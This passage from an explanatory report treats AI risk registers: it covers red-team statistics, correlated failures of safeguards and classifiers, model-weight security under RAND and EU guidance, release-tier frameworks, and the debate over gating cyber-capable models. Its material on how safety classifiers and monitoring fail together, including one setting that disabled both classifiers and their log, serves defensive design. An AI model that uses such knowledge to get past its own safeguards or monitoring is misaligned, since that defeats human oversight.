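For the weights row, a list of installed controls is not enough. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack, and RAND thinks a company can introduce these controls within six to 12 months. A company could install all 262 and still have a forgotten backup of the weights, so the hired team should begin with the least secure copy.

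A few failed attacks don't prove much. If $n$ independent teams all fail, the highest chance of success per team that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

For five teams, that is about 45%. To show that a similar team has less than a 1% chance of succeeding, the company would need about 300 teams, which nobody will pay for. The evidence column should therefore record how many teams tried and what budget and access they had, instead of just "passed".

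The results also go out of date, so Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. A new plug-in at the hospital would be enough reason to repeat the compromise test.

### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

The hospital's shared administrator account is one case of a general problem. Suppose that two controls each fail once in 100 attempts, and so together once in 10,000 if their failures are independent. Now suppose that the failure of a shared component, such as a login system, disables both. If the component fails with probability $s$ and the controls otherwise fail independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance of losing both is

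$$P = s + (1-s)\,p_1 p_2 .$$

If the shared component fails once in 200 attempts, this gives

$$P = 0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0051 ,$$

or about once in 196 attempts. Joint failure is about fifty times likelier than the simple multiplication suggested.

Adding a third control that depends on the same component hardly helps. If the new control also fails once in 100 attempts, $P$ falls only from 0.51% to 0.50%. Keeping two controls and making the shared component ten times as reliable would cut $P$ to 0.06%. A designer who can fund only one improvement should look for the shared part first. Anthropic's contractor traffic had such a part, a single setting that disabled both the classifiers and their log.

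Controls can also fail together without sharing any component. Two classifiers that learned from the same examples may miss the same attacks. To measure this, testers can collect attacks that beat the first classifier and try them on the second. Suppose each classifier misses 1% of attacks, and 30 out of 100 attacks that beat the first also beat the second. The joint failure rate is then $0.01 \times 0.3$, or 0.3%, which is thirty times the rate if the failures were independent. An adaptive attacker will look for attacks that beat both classifiers.

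Open models spread this problem across organisations. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them. A host can fix its model for everybody at once, while users of open weights have to install the fix themselves. If the hospital builds its main assistant and a checking model on the same open model, one well-chosen text might fool both.

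The register can show these connections if the designer lists, next to each assumption, the accounts, machines, suppliers and staff it depends on. If two assumptions share any of these, that is a reason not to multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

### How this compares with current guidance

Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after tampering, and how well society could withstand the harm. This assessment puts the model in a green, yellow, or red zone. A model is green, and can be released with open weights, only if it would remain broadly acceptable after somebody removed its safeguards. A yellow model needs restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unreleased pending another evaluation.

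The company's version without virology might qualify as green, while the full model is yellow at best, which matches the worked decision. But the framework relies on overall judgement rather than a formula, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. A register at least shows which assumption they disagree about. The framework also describes encryption and hardware locks as promising but unproven for the largest models, which is another reason to treat the encrypted release as second best.

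Toh and Jain would have an independent body assign each system to one of three tiers. The tier depends on the highest of four scores, which cover the system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The hospital's system would probably be in the top tier because it works in a high-consequence area of biology. The public could then not download its weights, and the operator would log all use. The scheme is simple to apply, but it could put a harmless scheduling tool for a virology laboratory in the same tier as a model that designs viruses.

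The UK AI Security Institute rates individual techniques for managing open models and describes the ratings as its researchers' best guesses. It considers filtered training data and audits with full access to the model two of the most important techniques, and both matter for the budget row. A rating can help a designer decide what to try first, but it can't replace the test, because a technique that stops an outside user with $1,000 may fail against an expert with a library.

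The EU code is the most detailed of these on weight security. Each company that signs must name the threat actors its security should stop, including insiders. It must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt stored copies, and check at least every six months who has access. It should use attested enclaves "as appropriate". These duties end when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

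The code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open model. A model can be weaker overall but better at virology, so a designer should rely on the exemption only if the open model is at least as good at the dangerous task.

Tse and colleagues would let developers do lighter evaluations of models well below the frontier, because such models add little to what adversaries already have. The EU's AI Office says that clauses based on this added, or marginal, risk should apply only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article from the German site digital-magazin.de. What adversaries already have can also change quickly. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability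 without presenting comparable evaluations.

Model developers must meet the legal duties behind the code whether or not they sign it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office began enforcing those duties on 2 August 2026. In late August, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that some of the questions concerned model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. A company with an up-to-date register would have many of the answers ready.

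The code binds model developers, so the hospital can't rely on it to cover the plug-in or the release function and has to keep those rows itself.

### Whether restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers

Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would use it for defence. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security firm Aisle, says that a capable model can give a beginner years' worth of hacking expertise. Restrictions can therefore slow its spread and raise attackers' costs, even if they don't stop states. But Baloo thinks restrictions hurt defenders more, because defenders need the same skills to find and understand flaws, and they are short of time, people and money. She compares the restrictions to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which in her view mainly delayed defenders.

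Hugging Face's trouble with commercial safeguards after the July intrusion partly supports her. Ondrejka (2026) says in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that Hugging Face's investigators used an open model, GLM-5.2, instead, which let them finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. As the article discloses, Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and has a commercial interest in easier access. The case shows that filters can block legitimate work, but not how many attacks they prevented.

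Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders would benefit more than attackers from wide access because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. Saxe adds that attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted models where staff watch for abuse, and that they can use open models that are only a few months behind. Saxe therefore wants advanced hacking abilities widely available on hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

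Much depends on whether attackers have an equally good alternative. In July 2026, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported mixed evidence. The security company Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 slightly better than Claude Code at detecting one common type of flaw, with an F1 score of 39% against 37% and a cost of about $0.17 per flaw found. But Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, said that no open model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

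If Anthropic was right, restricting Mythos gave defenders at most an extra year. The benefit depends on how many flaws they fixed in that time, and so partly on how many of them had access. Scott's *Why Anthropic’s closed approach may be safer than OpenAI’s* contrasts two programmes from April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group that included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. A week later, OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic's approach leaves fewer accounts to steal, but it reaches fewer of the organisations that have to fix the flaws.

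A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October led Lambert to reconsider the risks of open models. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also says the strain on security teams "seems like the system working". Both could be true. A disclosure may mean that defenders found a flaw first, or that attackers were already using it, so we can't settle the dispute by counting disclosures.

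For cybersecurity, the case for broad, monitored access to hosted models is fairly strong, because defenders can turn what they learn into a patch for everyone. The case is weaker for virus design, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Restricting access for virus design mainly burdens legitimate researchers, such as the gene-therapy group. The company can reduce that burden by vetting them quickly, which is easier for a few hundred laboratories than for everyone who maintains software.
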